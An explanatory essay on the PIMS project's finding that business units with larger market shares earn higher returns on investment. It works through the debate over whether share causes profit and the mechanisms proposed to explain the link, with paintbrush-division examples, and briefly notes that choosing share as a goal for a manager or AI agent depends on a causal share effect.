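# Market share and profitability: the PIMS correlation, the dispute over its cause, and market share as a goal for an AI agent

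## What was PIMS, and what would it mean for market share to cause profit?

The Profit Impact of Market Strategy (PIMS) project has gathered figures on the strategy and profits of individual businesses since the early 1970s. Large corporations supplied the figures, and researchers searched them for patterns that would hold across industries. The most famous is that businesses with a large share of their market tend to earn a higher return on the capital they use. Many firms took this as a reason to pursue market share. Scholars have argued for decades about whether the pattern justifies doing so, because a large share and a high return could both come from something else, such as a better product.

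PIMS grew out of an in-house study at General Electric (GE). In the 1960s GE ran businesses as different as light bulbs and nuclear power stations, and its senior managers wanted to know why some were so much more profitable than others. Sidney Schoeffler, an economist hired for the purpose, directed the work. *Competition and Business Strategy in Historical Perspective* (Ghemawat, 2002) dates GE's computer model, the "Profitability Optimization Model", to the first half of that decade, and reports that it seemed to account for a good part of the difference in returns among GE's businesses. Business schools at the time still taught strategy case by case, on the view that every business was unique, but corporations that owned dozens of businesses wanted a common yardstick and turned to consultants or their own planning departments for one.

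The project's sample was narrow while it covered a single company. In 1972 it opened to other firms under the Marketing Science Institute, a non-profit that brings companies together with academic researchers. Robert Buzzell of Harvard Business School was the institute's executive director, and Farris and Moore (2004), in *The Profit Impact of Marketing Strategy Project*, count him among the small group who made the project possible. By Ghemawat's figures, the database covered 620 business units from 57 diversified corporations by the mid-1970s. Around the same time, a new membership organisation, the Strategic Planning Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took over the project. Member companies sent in their data and received reports for their own planning.

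PIMS Associates, a small consultancy with offices in London and St Gallen, now runs the database under the trade name pims.ai, reportedly after a management buy-out in 2022. The firm's profile on Clutch, a directory of service companies, puts the database at "over 4,500 businesses", while *Operations Room 3.0*, Metaphorum's notice for a talk by one of the firm's associates, puts it at more than 12,000. The larger number is probably a count of observations, since the database keeps several overlapping snapshots of many units. New clients still add records, but the collection is weighted heavily towards North American manufacturing before 2000.

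### What one record contains

The unit of observation in PIMS is the business unit, a part of a firm "selling a distinct set of products to an identifiable set of customers" against definite rivals. Clark and Griliches, who used the data to study research spending in *Productivity Growth and R&D at the Business Level* (1984), add that this was usually an operating division and sometimes a product line within one. The choice of unit matters because a conglomerate that makes both turbines and toasters has no single market, and so no single market share, and its published accounts blend the profits of the two businesses.

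The company filled in a long questionnaire for each unit, and the early database held four years of figures per business. Some of the questions Farris and Moore list cover how many customers the market has, how often they buy, how far along its life cycle the product is, and whether major competitors have recently entered or left. Others cover the market shares of the business's three largest competitors, its prices and costs relative to theirs, and the percentages of its products that are better than, equal to or worse than theirs. The rest cover accounting figures, from sales and advertising to inventories, plant and net income, and include the size of the served market, the part of a market in which the business says it competes. PIMS calculates a business's market share by dividing its sales by the size of its served market.

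No company wanted outsiders to see its accounts, so the dollar amounts in the database are multiplied by a disguise factor. A researcher can't learn a division's real size from its recorded sales, but ratios remain accurate. If profit and capital are both recorded at three times their true value, profit divided by capital is still correct, and the same goes for sales divided by the served market. This is one reason PIMS research focuses on shares and rates of return, with little on absolute profits.

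The companies supplied all of this information themselves, and Clark and Griliches acknowledge the problems that creates. The Strategic Planning Institute issued guidelines for defining a business, but each company decided where to draw the boundary. The reported number of competitors and relative quality of the product also depended partly on what the respondent believed. But a firm that wanted useful planning advice had a motive to report its share accurately, and the institute's analysts checked every submission for consistency and went back to the company about gross errors. These checks would catch a misplaced decimal point, but would be much less likely to reveal that a manager had defined the market a little too narrowly around his own products.

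The sample also consists mainly of established divisions of big corporations. Clark and Griliches found that the participating companies were mostly large and diversified, and almost all were in the Fortune 1000 list of the biggest American firms. A business that closed after eighteen months could not supply four years of figures. PIMS is therefore a weaker guide to start-ups or to businesses that failed while trying to gain a large share.

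### Share and return, worked through for one business

Suppose a corporation's paintbrush division sells one million brushes a year at $10 each. All sellers together, including this division, sell eight million brushes a year for $50 million. The largest rival has 32 per cent of that revenue, and the next two have 12 and 6 per cent. The division has $5 million of capital invested in it and makes an operating profit of $1 million before tax.

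| Measure | How to calculate it | The paintbrush division |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Its sales revenue ÷ revenue of all sellers | $10m ÷ $50m = 20% |
| Unit share | Units it sells ÷ all units sold | 1m ÷ 8m = 12.5% |
| Relative share (largest rival) | Its share ÷ the largest rival's share | 20 ÷ 32 = 0.63 |
| Relative share (three largest rivals) | Its share ÷ their combined share | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 |
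| Return on investment (ROI) | Pretax operating profit ÷ capital invested | $1m ÷ $5m = 20% |
| Return on sales | Profit ÷ sales revenue | $1m ÷ $10m = 10% |

"Share" on its own means revenue share. Here it exceeds unit share because the division's brushes cost more than the market average of $6.25; a discount brand's revenue share would be lower than its unit share. Relative share compares a business with its rivals. A business with 20 per cent of a market is the leader if its largest rival has 8 per cent, but a distant second if that rival has 60.

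ROI equals return on sales multiplied by the sales that each dollar of capital supports. For the brush division, that is 10 per cent times two, or 20 per cent. The division can therefore raise its ROI without earning more on each brush if it makes the same sales with less plant and stock.

The division's market share can depend heavily on how it defines its served market. Suppose nearly all its brushes go to professional decorators, who spend $25 million a year on brushes. If the division reports that it serves only decorators, its share is close to 40 per cent. If it reports that it serves everyone who buys a brush, its share is 20 per cent. Its ROI is the same in both cases. Both answers are honest, and often neither is more correct than the other.

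Elasticity is the percentage change in profit that goes with a one per cent change in share:

elasticity = (change in profit ÷ profit) ÷ (change in share ÷ share)

One per cent here means one per cent of the share, so for the brush division it is a move from 20 to 20.2 per cent of the market. With an elasticity of 0.5, profit would then be higher by half a per cent, or $5,000. A whole percentage point, from 20 to 21, is a five per cent change in share and would go with roughly $25,000. The distinction is easy to lose, and it is larger for small businesses: to a business with 5 per cent of its market, one extra point is a change of a fifth. (For a business that is losing money, elasticity has no sensible meaning, because a percentage change in a negative profit could point either way.)

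### Correlation, prediction and the share effect

Much of the quarrel over PIMS comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

The PIMS researchers sorted their records by market share and compared average returns. In 1975 they reported that businesses with large shares earned more, on average, than businesses with small ones. This is a correlation, which describes how two quantities go together in a group of businesses over a certain period.

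PIMS built its models to do something close to predicting a business's profit from its market share. According to Ghemawat, the researchers ran regressions, which fit an equation relating past returns to share, product quality, investment, marketing, research spending and several dozen other variables, each with its own weight. The result was a benchmark return for a business with given characteristics, which the programme calls "par", after golf. If par for the brush division were 24 per cent, its actual ROI of 20 per cent would suggest that something was wrong.

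Market share can be an excellent predictor of profit without causing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle back up would not prevent one. A bank can likewise use a division's market share to estimate its earnings, even if share doesn't cause profit. A variable that is correlated with profit may also add nothing to a forecast that already accounts for product quality and costs.

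The share effect is the change in profit that results from changing market share while everything else that affects profit stays fixed. For the brush division, it means comparing the division at 20 per cent with the same division at 30 per cent, in the same year, with the same managers and the same brushes. Only one of the two ever exists, so a researcher has to use some other business in place of the missing one, and a business that really has 30 per cent of its market is likely to differ in other ways too. A regression can adjust directly only for differences that the questionnaire measured, and the questionnaire missed some, such as the skill of the managers.

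Managers also cannot raise market share directly. They have to cut the price, improve the product, advertise or buy a competitor, and each of these has its own effect on profit. Suppose the brush division cuts its price from $10 to $9 and sells 1.2 million brushes, and that each extra brush costs $6 to make and sell. Revenue rises to $10.8 million, and share rises to just under 22 per cent if the market's total revenue barely changes. Profit falls from $1 million to $600,000. The fall is mostly due to the price cut and does not show that the effect of share on profit is negative. The extra share may bring some benefit, perhaps better terms from suppliers, but that benefit would have to exceed $400,000 a year for the price cut to increase profit.

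Early accounts of PIMS did not always separate these questions. A notice in *Planning Review*, *Market share, profitability, and business strategy* (1975), reported that the data showed share to be "a major determinant of business profitability". The word "determinant" suggests that share causes profit, but the researchers had only a correlation and a set of regressions.

Anyone who sets market share as a goal for a manager or an AI agent expects that changing share will change profit. That expectation can be wrong even when the correlation is real and share forecasts profit well, so whether the goal makes sense depends on the share effect.

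Two quantities can be correlated even if the first does not affect the second. One possible reason is a common cause, a factor that raises both. Among schoolchildren, for example, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Similarly, a paintbrush that holds more paint and sheds fewer bristles might win more customers and also sell at a higher price. Its maker would then have a large market share and a high return, even if neither affected the other.

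The other pattern is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. People who see a doctor every week are on average in worse health than people who never go, mainly because illness sends people to doctors. Similarly, profit may increase market share, because a profitable business has money for advertising, new products and extra salespeople. Having several years of figures on each business helps, since one can check whether share rose before or after profit did. But the order of events is not conclusive, because a firm that expects a good year may expand ahead of it.

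## What did PIMS report about share and returns?

In 1975 Robert Buzzell, Bradley Gale and Ralph Sultan brought the share finding to a wide audience with *Market Share – A Key to Profitability* in the *Harvard Business Review*. They had circulated the analysis a year earlier as a Marketing Science Institute working paper, *Market share, profitability, and business strategy*. Comparing about 600 businesses, they found that those with a market share ten percentage points higher typically had a pretax ROI about five points higher.

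For the paintbrush division, with $5 million of capital, five points of ROI would add $250,000 a year to its $1 million profit. But the five-point figure comes from comparing different businesses rather than following the same ones as they gained share.

### Where the extra return came from

Buzzell, Gale and Sultan found that most of the difference in ROI came from the margin on sales, while sales per dollar of capital varied little with share. This is evidence against the idea that market leaders had higher ROI only because their factories were older. PIMS values plant at what the business paid for it, less depreciation, so an old factory counts as very little capital and raises measured ROI. If older factories explained the gap, it would have appeared mainly in sales per dollar of capital.

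The largest difference in costs was in purchases, the amount a business pays outside suppliers for materials, parts and services. Purchases came to 45 per cent of sales for businesses with less than 10 per cent of their market and 33 per cent for those with more than 40 per cent, a difference of 12 cents per dollar of sales. The brush division makes two dollars of sales for each dollar of capital, so a saving of that size would add 24 points to its ROI if its other costs did not rise.

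A firm may have a low ratio of purchases to sales because it makes more of its own parts. A brush maker that starts carving its own handles buys less from outside but spends more on wages and machinery. If this explained the leaders' lower ratio, their manufacturing costs should have been higher as a percentage of sales, but the three authors pointed out that these costs barely varied with share. They thought bulk buying and bargaining power were probably part of the explanation. Price also affects the ratio, because sales are the denominator. A firm that charges more for the same brush lowers its ratio even if it pays its suppliers the same amount, and leaders did charge somewhat more than smaller rivals.

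Farris, Parry and Webster (1989), in *Accounting for the Market Share-ROI Relationship*, repeated the breakdown with 2,124 PIMS businesses. Again, almost all of the variation in ROI associated with share was in return on sales, and the largest part of that was in purchases. They also warned against mistaking such a breakdown for an explanation. Profit is sales minus costs, so a business with lower purchases has a higher profit by definition, unless some other cost is higher. Explaining the pattern still requires finding out why leaders' purchases are lower.

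Leaders also reported better products than small-share businesses did, and spent a larger part of their sales revenue on research. The research spending on its own would have lowered their current profit. The quality gap makes it harder to credit share with the higher returns, because better products could have produced both the share and the returns. The gap also partly reflects what managers believed about their own products.

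### Markets where leaders gained most

The five-point average covers very different markets. For products that customers buy infrequently, such as machinery and household appliances, market leaders earned about 28 points more ROI than businesses with small shares. For products they buy often, the advantage was about 10 points.

The paper attributes this to risk. It's hard to judge a machine that has to last fifteen years before buying it, so a buyer may pay extra for a well-known make. There is much less risk in trying a new brand of biscuit, because a buyer who dislikes it has lost very little and can choose another next week.

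Leaders also had a larger advantage where there were many small customers (27 points) than where a few large customers did most of the buying (19 points). A large customer can demand a discount even from the leader, which a single household cannot do.

Both results fit the view that share itself is valuable, but neither is strong evidence for it, because quality might also be more profitable in markets where customers rely on a maker's reputation, and a maker of superior goods can more easily charge extra for them when it sells to thousands of small buyers. The results do show that the average can't be applied to every market. A food company that expected five points of ROI from ten points of share would be relying on an average based in good part on machinery and appliances.

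### Good managers, and the cost of growing

Many people who later cited the article overlooked two passages in it. In one, the authors named the quality of management as a possible common cause. Good managers might both win a large market share and keep costs down. The authors allowed that some of these managers might just have been lucky. They treated this as one of several explanations that could all be partly true, and did not try to measure how much of the five points it accounted for. *The relationship between return on investment and the market share*, a later literature review by de Wit and Steyn (1988), concluded that neither this article nor a 1974 PIMS article had explained the link convincingly.

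The other passage reported that businesses gaining share earned 1 to 2 points less ROI than businesses holding their share steady. One would expect this if growth requires advertising, new products and low prices, because accountants charge most of that cost against profit immediately, while any benefit comes later.

For the brush division, 1 to 2 points of ROI are worth $50,000 to $100,000 a year. If it gives up $100,000 a year for five years to gain ten points of share, it will have spent $500,000. If share causes the whole difference in ROI that PIMS found, the division will then earn an extra $250,000 a year and recover the money in two years. If better managers cause the difference, the added share will not raise the division's earnings, because its managers will be the same, and it will not recover the money.

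The penalty for gaining share is also only a correlation. Growing businesses may be younger than those that hold steady, or may have been less profitable before they began to grow, so the figure doesn't establish that an established division would lose 1 to 2 points by trying to gain share. But even on the most favourable reading, the PIMS data gave no reason to expect a quick return from doing so.

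### Build, hold or harvest

Buzzell, Gale and Sultan used their results to give advice on three strategies. A business builds when it tries to increase its share, for example with new products or more marketing. It holds when it tries to keep the share it has. It harvests when it lets its share decline in exchange for more profit and cash now.

They saw building share as most urgent for businesses that were too small to survive. In most markets, they argued, there is a minimum share below which a business can't remain viable, and its owner has to choose between investing heavily and getting out. They gave the example of the computer industry, which General Electric and RCA had both left, apparently because they decided they were too small. Because building share lowered returns in the short run, they presented it as a long-term investment whose benefits managers should weigh against its cost.

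Their advice on holding share depended on the size of the business. Leaders tended to earn the most when they sold superior products at premium prices and outspent their main rivals, relative to sales, on marketing and research. Small-share businesses did best with slightly lower prices and modest spending. These results suggest that a follower should not copy the leader. A small brush maker that adopted a large one's advertising budget would be spreading the cost over far fewer brushes.

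The authors thought that only businesses with large shares could generally harvest successfully. Leaders that lost share earned slightly more over the period than leaders that defended it, while smaller businesses showed no clear pattern. Again, some of these businesses had lost share to a competitor rather than by choice.

The article thus advised giving up market share in some circumstances as well as gaining it. The correlation alone, however, does not justify building share. De Wit and Steyn noted that these strategies would be useful to a company if researchers could prove a positive relationship between share and ROI. But a positive relationship is not enough either, because an owner who pays for ten points of share needs the effect on profit to be large enough to cover their cost.

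### Stars, cash cows and dogs

Managers valued market share before PIMS published any numbers. The notice of the working paper in *Market share, profitability, and business strategy* said that most businessmen already believed share and profit were very strongly related. De Wit and Steyn cite a 1972 American study that found a widespread assumption that firms should maximise share at all cost. The PIMS researchers added evidence from a large sample and a simple ratio of ten points of market share to five points of return on investment.

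The Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, had meanwhile illustrated the idea with its growth-share matrix, a square divided into four boxes. A corporation places each of its businesses in a box according to how fast the market is growing and the business's relative share, usually measured against its largest rival.

| | Relative share high | Relative share low |
|---|---|---|
| **Market growing fast** | Star: earns well but needs capital to keep up with the market | Question mark: needs a lot of capital and earns little |
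| **Market growing slowly** | Cash cow: earns more than it can usefully reinvest | Dog: earns little and has poor prospects |

The corporation was supposed to spend the money from its cash cows on the most promising question marks, so that they would become stars, and later cash cows when their markets slowed down, and to close or sell most of its dogs. The consultants justified using relative share by the experience curve, the idea that a firm's unit costs fall as its total past output grows, so the largest producer should have the lowest costs. This reasoning did not depend on PIMS, but if it were correct, one would expect the correlation that PIMS found.

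The matrix is easy to use because it considers only relative share and market growth, and leaves out profit. The brush division has a relative share of 0.63. If its market is growing at 2 per cent a year, the division is classed as a dog, although it earns 20 per cent on its capital. An owner who followed the matrix strictly might sell a good business to finance a worse one. Paul Farris and John Farley note, in the first chapter of the book that Farris and Moore edited, that diversified companies were using such matrices to help allocate money, which directed more of it to units with strong competitive positions.

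Buzzell and Gale tried to correct some of this in *The PIMS Principles* (1987), which summed up the project after its database had grown to about 3,000 business units. They repeated that share and profitability were strongly related, but said the quality of a business's products relative to its competitors' mattered most. In a passage quoted by the trade site Process Excellence Network, they called it "the most important single factor affecting a business unit's performance" in the long run. They also reported that many supposed dogs and question marks generated cash, while many cash cows did not. Their advice was therefore closer to improving the product than to pursuing growth, although they still expected a better product to bring a larger share.

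By then the cruder version had circulated for years. McLagan (1981), in *Market share*, wrote that the Strategic Planning Institute and the Boston Consulting Group had developed their methods far beyond the original concepts, but companies were using simplified theories in much of their planning. He added that the concepts dated from before the oil shocks of the 1970s. Boyd, Haller and Allessio (1982), in *Market‐Share Madness*, complained that the notion of market share had "ravaged" American boardrooms for a generation. They accepted that many share leaders had done very well, probably because they produced at low cost, but argued that share alone did not guarantee a high profit.

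By the mid-1990s, according to *Are U.S. Managers Superstitious about Market Share?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, companies often tied their goals and their executives' incentives partly to share, and business journalists wrote as if bigger were better. The article was a polemic against the idea that share causes profit, and its general claims about managers are hard to check, but it also included specific examples. Alex Trotman, the head of Ford, had announced a goal of 30 per cent of the American market. In reply, Robert Lutz, the president of Chrysler, asked what the value of being big was and argued that firms chasing share end up buying sales with excessive incentives.

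### How reliable were the data?

A company's choice of served market can change its share by even more than it did for the brush division. For example, a firm might sell $6 million of boat varnish a year in a country where customers spend $60 million on wood varnish, including $15 million on boat varnish. Its share is 10 per cent (6 ÷ 60) if it reports wood varnish as its served market, and 40 per cent (6 ÷ 15) if it reports boat varnish. By the PIMS average, thirty more points of share go with fifteen more points of ROI, but this firm's sales and profit are the same whichever market it reports.

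Gerard Tellis and Peter Golder, two marketing scholars, objected in *First to Market, First to Fail* (1996) that respondents could describe their markets narrowly and so appear to have large shares. This would create a false correlation if successful businesses tended to draw narrower boundaries, which could easily happen without any dishonesty. A varnish maker that earns good money from boat owners may come to think of itself as a boat varnish firm, while one that earns little anywhere still thinks of every varnish buyer as a possible customer. If some managers drew the boundary too narrowly and others too widely, without regard to profit, their errors would instead make the relationship look weaker than it is.

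PIMS told companies to count only the part of the market that they seriously targeted, with suitable products and specific marketing efforts. The companies also had an interest in getting sound advice, and together these points are a fair answer to the charge of boasting. They don't resolve the case of the varnish firm, which has followed the instructions and believes its answer.

A better test uses market shares calculated by someone other than the firms themselves. Coate (1983), in *Market Share and Profitability*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, took the shares of 123 large firms from a separate commercial database and used census figures to measure how concentrated their industries were. He divided each firm's share by the combined share of the four largest firms in the industry, averaged the result over all the firm's businesses, and compared it with after-tax return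 on sales. After he adjusted for advertising, research, growth and several other factors, an increase of 0.2 in this relative share was associated with a return on sales a little over one percentage point higher.

Hagin (1985), in *Efficiency in the Market Share and Profitability Relationship*, likewise found a positive relationship among American manufacturers when he measured share as a company's sales in each line of business divided by the size of the industry in the census. Census categories may group products that no customer would compare, but a successful firm can't adjust them to suit itself. The correlation therefore doesn't come only from how PIMS respondents defined their markets, although their definitions may have affected its size.

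Tellis and Golder also complained that the database contained no defunct companies. Suppose ten small firms cut their prices to win share, and five become leaders with an ROI of 30 per cent while the other five go bankrupt. A researcher who later studied only the survivors would think building share was far safer than it was. The effect on the correlation is less clear, because failing businesses with small shares would have lowered the average return of small-share businesses, so including them might have made the relationship steeper. The omission therefore weakens the advice to build share more than it weakens the finding that leaders earn more.

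Henry Mintzberg and his co-authors made a similar point in *Strategy Safari* (1998), writing that the database, with its large and established firms, was better suited to "being there rather than getting there". Hagin reports that the businesses in one well-known PIMS study had an average share of 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in an attempt to replicate it. A sample with such a high average contains few of the small firms that a strategy of building market share is meant to help.

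The businesses in the 1975 article were also mainly North American manufacturers. The project opened a European branch in 1982, and the database later included roughly 1,000 businesses from continental Europe and 600 from Britain, but trade and service businesses still made up less than a tenth of it. Its managers say that the main patterns have remained stable as the database has grown, and that they hold in industries as different as cars and food. This makes it unlikely that the finding was an accident of the first 600 businesses, but it is weaker evidence about shops, banks and software companies.

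The Strategic Planning Institute went further and claimed to have found universal laws of the marketplace. Lubatkin and Pitts (1983), in *PIMS*, conceded that some of the critics' charges might be justified but found the model still valid and extremely valuable. Lubatkin and Pitts (1985), in *The PIMS and the Policy Perspective*, wrote that the controversy was about the claim to universal laws. Share and returns can be positively related on average across 2,000 varied businesses and still be negatively related in some of their industries. The project's own researchers had found that the leader's advantage was almost three times as large for some products as for others.

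De Wit and Steyn looked for the relationship among listed South African retailers and furniture companies between 1975 and 1985. They sorted the companies into four groups and calculated the correlation between share and ROI within each group for each year. Only three of the 44 correlations were positive and statistically significant, so they concluded that no meaningful relationship existed. That conclusion is too strong, because the groups were so small that even a correlation of 0.83 among five companies was not statistically significant. They also treated each group of listed companies as a complete market. The direction of the relationship differed between groups. In the group that included the clothing retailers Edgars and Wooltru, companies with larger shares tended to earn higher returns in all eleven years. In the group that included the supermarket chains OK Bazaars and Pick 'n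 Pay, they tended to earn lower returns in all eleven.

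## How could a larger share raise profit?

Economists and consultants have proposed several ways that gaining share could itself make a business more profitable. Some would lower its costs, while others would let it charge more or sell more at the same price. These mechanisms depend on different conditions and would produce different patterns in the data, so researchers can in principle tell them apart.

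### Economies of scale

Economies of scale are reductions in the cost per unit that come from producing more in a given period. The paintbrush division makes a million brushes a year at a total cost of $9 million. If each extra brush costs $6, the other $3 million must go on fixed costs such as rent and product design, which stay the same however many brushes it makes. Those fixed costs come to $3 a brush at a million brushes a year but would be $1.50 at two million, so the full cost of a brush would fall from $9 to $7.50. At a price of $10, the profit on each brush would rise from $1 to $2.50.

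The savings from making more stop at some point. If a brush factory's cost per brush is lowest at a million brushes a year, a firm that sells four million needs four factories, and it makes each brush for about the same cost as a smaller rival with one factory. The larger firm may still save on design or advertising, which it pays for only once.

If scale explains why leaders earn more, a business's unit cost should rise in any year when its output drops. Two businesses with the same output should also have similar costs, even if one has 40 per cent of a small market and the other has 4 per cent of a large one. And manufacturing costs should be a smaller share of leaders' revenue, which is not what Buzzell, Gale and Sultan found in 1975.

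### The experience curve

Scale depends on how much a business produces in a year, while experience depends on how much it has produced in total. For this reason, Langlois (1999), in *Scale, Scope and the Reuse of Knowledge*, calls the learning curve "a quite different notion of 'scale'". Two firms that each make a million brushes a year have the same scale, but the teaching note *Learning by Doing* (2025) points out that they may have very different experience.

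Aircraft makers have known the pattern since at least the 1930s. In an example from Hirschmann's (1964) *Profit from the Learning Curve*, the eighth plane took 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth. In the 1960s Bruce Henderson, the founder of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), extended the idea from labour to all the costs of a product, and his firm named the result the experience curve. He said costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time cumulative output doubled.

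On an 80 per cent curve, each doubling cuts unit cost by a fifth. If the thousandth unit costs $100, then

unit cost = $100 × (cumulative output ÷ 1,000)^−0.322

where −0.322 is the power of 2 that equals 0.8.

| Cumulative output | Unit cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 |
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 4,000 | $64 |
| 8,000 | $51.20 |

Each doubling saves fewer dollars than the one before and takes twice as many units.

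A business with a larger share gains experience faster because it sells more each year. A leader that has always sold four times as much as a follower is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is $64 when the follower's is $100. If both sell at $110, the leader makes $46 a unit and the follower makes $10. In his original essay for BCG, Henderson argued that rivals' costs tend to move in parallel if they have similar histories and their relative shares stay the same. Under the formula above, the leader's cost would remain 36 per cent lower however much both firms produced. BCG's later restatement, *BCG Classics Revisited*, called this a "self-perpetuating cost advantage".

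Extra share lowers unit cost much more when a product is new. Suppose the brush division has already made ten million brushes, and for the next five years makes 1.5 million a year instead of one million. By the end it has made 17.5 million brushes in total instead of 15 million, and its unit cost is about 5 per cent lower than it would have been. If it had started with only one million brushes, the same expansion would have lowered its unit cost by about 11 per cent.

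Lower costs raise profit only if prices fall less than costs do. Henderson warned in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed* (1974) that a leader that holds its price steady while costs fall attracts new competitors, who grow quickly and may end up with lower costs than the leader. He thought a leader could keep its position only by cutting prices in line with costs, which passes much of the saving on to customers.

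Firms may even compete away the gain in advance by selling at a loss to build experience sooner. *The learning curve in a competitive industry* presents a theoretical model of a market that anyone can enter and in which no firm can influence the price. Mature firms in the model earn a return on what they have learned, but this only repays their early losses, so their overall profit is zero. A sample of established businesses, like the one in PIMS, would include many of the profitable later years and few of the early losses.

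The evidence for the curve is also stronger than the evidence that experience causes it. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, recalls that the idea arose when his firm compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated output. For some products, prices fell by about 25 per cent with each doubling of output. But the comparison used prices rather than costs, and the whole industry's output rather than each firm's, so it could not show that the firm with the most experience had the lowest costs. Henderson admitted that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism.

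The same pattern can appear when costs simply fall over time. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation, imagines solar panels whose cost falls by 20 per cent every two years for reasons unrelated to production. If cumulative output also happens to double every two years, the figures fit an 80 per cent curve perfectly, but making more panels would not lower a firm's costs. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the link between cost and cumulative output is one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is too little direct evidence that organisations' learning from experience causes it. The classic 1936 paper on the cost of airframes offered three explanations, and two of them also fit ordinary economies of scale. To separate learning from economies of scale, a researcher would need to compare businesses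 with the same current output and see whether those that had produced more in the past had lower costs.

### When rivals can copy the learning

Experience gives a firm an advantage only over rivals that cannot get the same knowledge some other way. According to Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, as much as 90 per cent of a new memory chip's early output may be defective, and practice can bring this below 10 per cent. They studied seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 and estimated that costs fell by about 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubled, as on the curve above. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one.

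A leader loses most of its cost advantage if firms learn even a third as much from each chip another firm makes as from each of their own. Suppose the leader has made 40 per cent of all chips so far and a follower has made 10 per cent. If neither learned anything from other firms, the leader would have four times the follower's experience, and its costs would be 36 per cent lower. With learning from other firms included, the leader's experience is 60 (40 plus a third of 60) and the follower's is 40 (10 plus a third of 90). The leader then has only 1.5 times as much experience, and its costs are about 12 per cent lower.

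Knowledge spreads when engineers change jobs or firms license their technology. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. They estimated a similar rate of learning, around 22 per cent, and found that much of it crossed borders. They suspect that customers and suppliers carry knowledge between foundries, though their data cannot identify the channel. They also note that firms can withhold their best technology. Netflix can keep more of what it learns to itself. It uses data on its subscribers to judge which new shows will appeal, and *Learning by Doing* notes that its competitors have no access to those data.

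A leader can lose its advantage even if nobody copies it. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips gave little help with the next, so a leader had to rebuild most of its advantage with each new generation. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that a firm's past experience loses value over time. The faster this happens, the more a firm's costs depend on its recent output rather than its total output to date.

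### Market power

Market power is the ability to influence the prices a company pays or charges. A bristle supplier that sells much of its output to one brush maker may accept a lower price to avoid losing that customer. Shops may likewise make concessions to keep a brand their customers expect to find. Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego (2022), in *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit*, give the example of PepsiCo's snacks division, which uses its leading share to get better shelf space in American shops. A market leader may also be able to charge consumers more if they have few good alternatives.

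This is why share relative to rivals matters so much for market power. The brush division's largest rival has 32 per cent of the market, so a bristle supplier probably values the rival's orders more, and a shopkeeper who wants a discount can threaten to give the division's shelf space to the rival. If the division had 20 per cent and its rivals had 2 per cent each, it would be by far the most important customer for bristle suppliers.

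High prices also attract newcomers, so they last only where entry is difficult. *How Competitive Forces Shape Strategy* (Harvard Business Review, 1979), by Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, describes such barriers. A newcomer may have to spend heavily on advertising or research, and cannot recover the money if it fails. Brewers protect themselves by combining well-known brands with economies of scale in production, distribution and marketing. Anyone with a workshop can make a decent paintbrush, so a brush maker that raised its price from $10 to $15 would probably soon face new competitors.

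Buying share, which means gaining it by cutting price relative to rivals, works against this route because the benefit was supposed to be a higher price. The division would later have to raise its price and somehow keep the customers who came for the lower one.

If market power explains the leaders' returns, they should pay less for the same materials and charge more for comparable products, and their advantage should be greatest where entry is hard. Large-share businesses in PIMS had low purchases relative to sales, which is consistent with market power but also with other explanations.

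The profits of small firms can also help show whether high profit comes from a firm's own share or from market concentration. In a concentrated market, where a few firms make most of the sales, those firms may all keep their prices high, which lets small rivals do the same. If both large and small firms in such a market earn well, the cause is probably concentration, and a small firm might gain little by growing large.

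### Popularity as a signal of quality

Many buyers cannot judge a product before they buy it, so they go by what other people chose. Someone who knows nothing about paintbrushes may pick the best-selling brand, assuming that decorators buy it because it is good. This gives the market leader more customers for the same advertising, and perhaps lets it charge a little more. Toyota has appealed to this reasoning with the slogan "#1 for a Reason", which Bhattacharya and colleagues cite.

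Inferring quality from popularity is reasonable only if the earlier buyers knew something about the product's quality. If a brand leads because it was half price for a year, its popularity is poor evidence of quality, and buyers who remember the discount may even take it as a sign of low quality. Popularity should also matter less to buyers who can judge a product's quality themselves or already know the maker well.

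More demand need not lead to higher prices. Metrick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Price Versus Quantity*, found that high-quality mutual funds and car makers sold more units than low-quality ones, but not at a higher price or retail markup. In such a market, a good reputation raises profit only by increasing the number of sales. The finding also shows why a signalling effect is hard to detect, since good products may simply sell more. A researcher would need to see opinions of a product improve after its share rose, even though the product had not changed.

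Popularity can also put buyers off. People who buy luxury shoes pay partly for exclusivity. Bhattacharya and colleagues, drawing on Hellofs and Jacobson (1999), argue that selling a product widely can make it seem less exclusive and so lower its perceived quality. They cite Louboutin, which specialises in high-fashion stilettos, as an example of a niche firm. Such a firm usually has to sell outside its original niche to gain much share, and may then lose its appeal to the customers who valued it most.

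*The Quality of Economic Output* reports that market share and customer satisfaction are not positively related across firms, and are often negatively related. This may be because a firm with many customers has to serve more varied tastes with the same product. But satisfaction measures only the opinions of existing customers, so popularity may still attract new buyers as a signal of quality.

### Network effects and switching costs

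A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each customer as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is nearly useless to someone whose friends all use a different one. Switching costs are what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to move a company's payroll records and retrain its staff. Bhattacharya and colleagues expected a larger share to raise profit more where switching costs are high, because a firm can then raise its prices with less risk of losing customers.

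In such markets it can make sense to lose money at first. Suppose a payroll software firm loses $100 on each new customer, through a cheap first year and free help with moving records. It then earns $40 each time a customer renews, and 80 per cent of its customers renew each year. If the firm discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the renewals it can expect from one new customer are worth

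$40 × 0.8 ÷ (1.1 − 0.8) ≈ $107

so it just recovers its $100. If only 70 per cent renew, the renewals are worth $70, and the firm loses $30 on every customer it gains.

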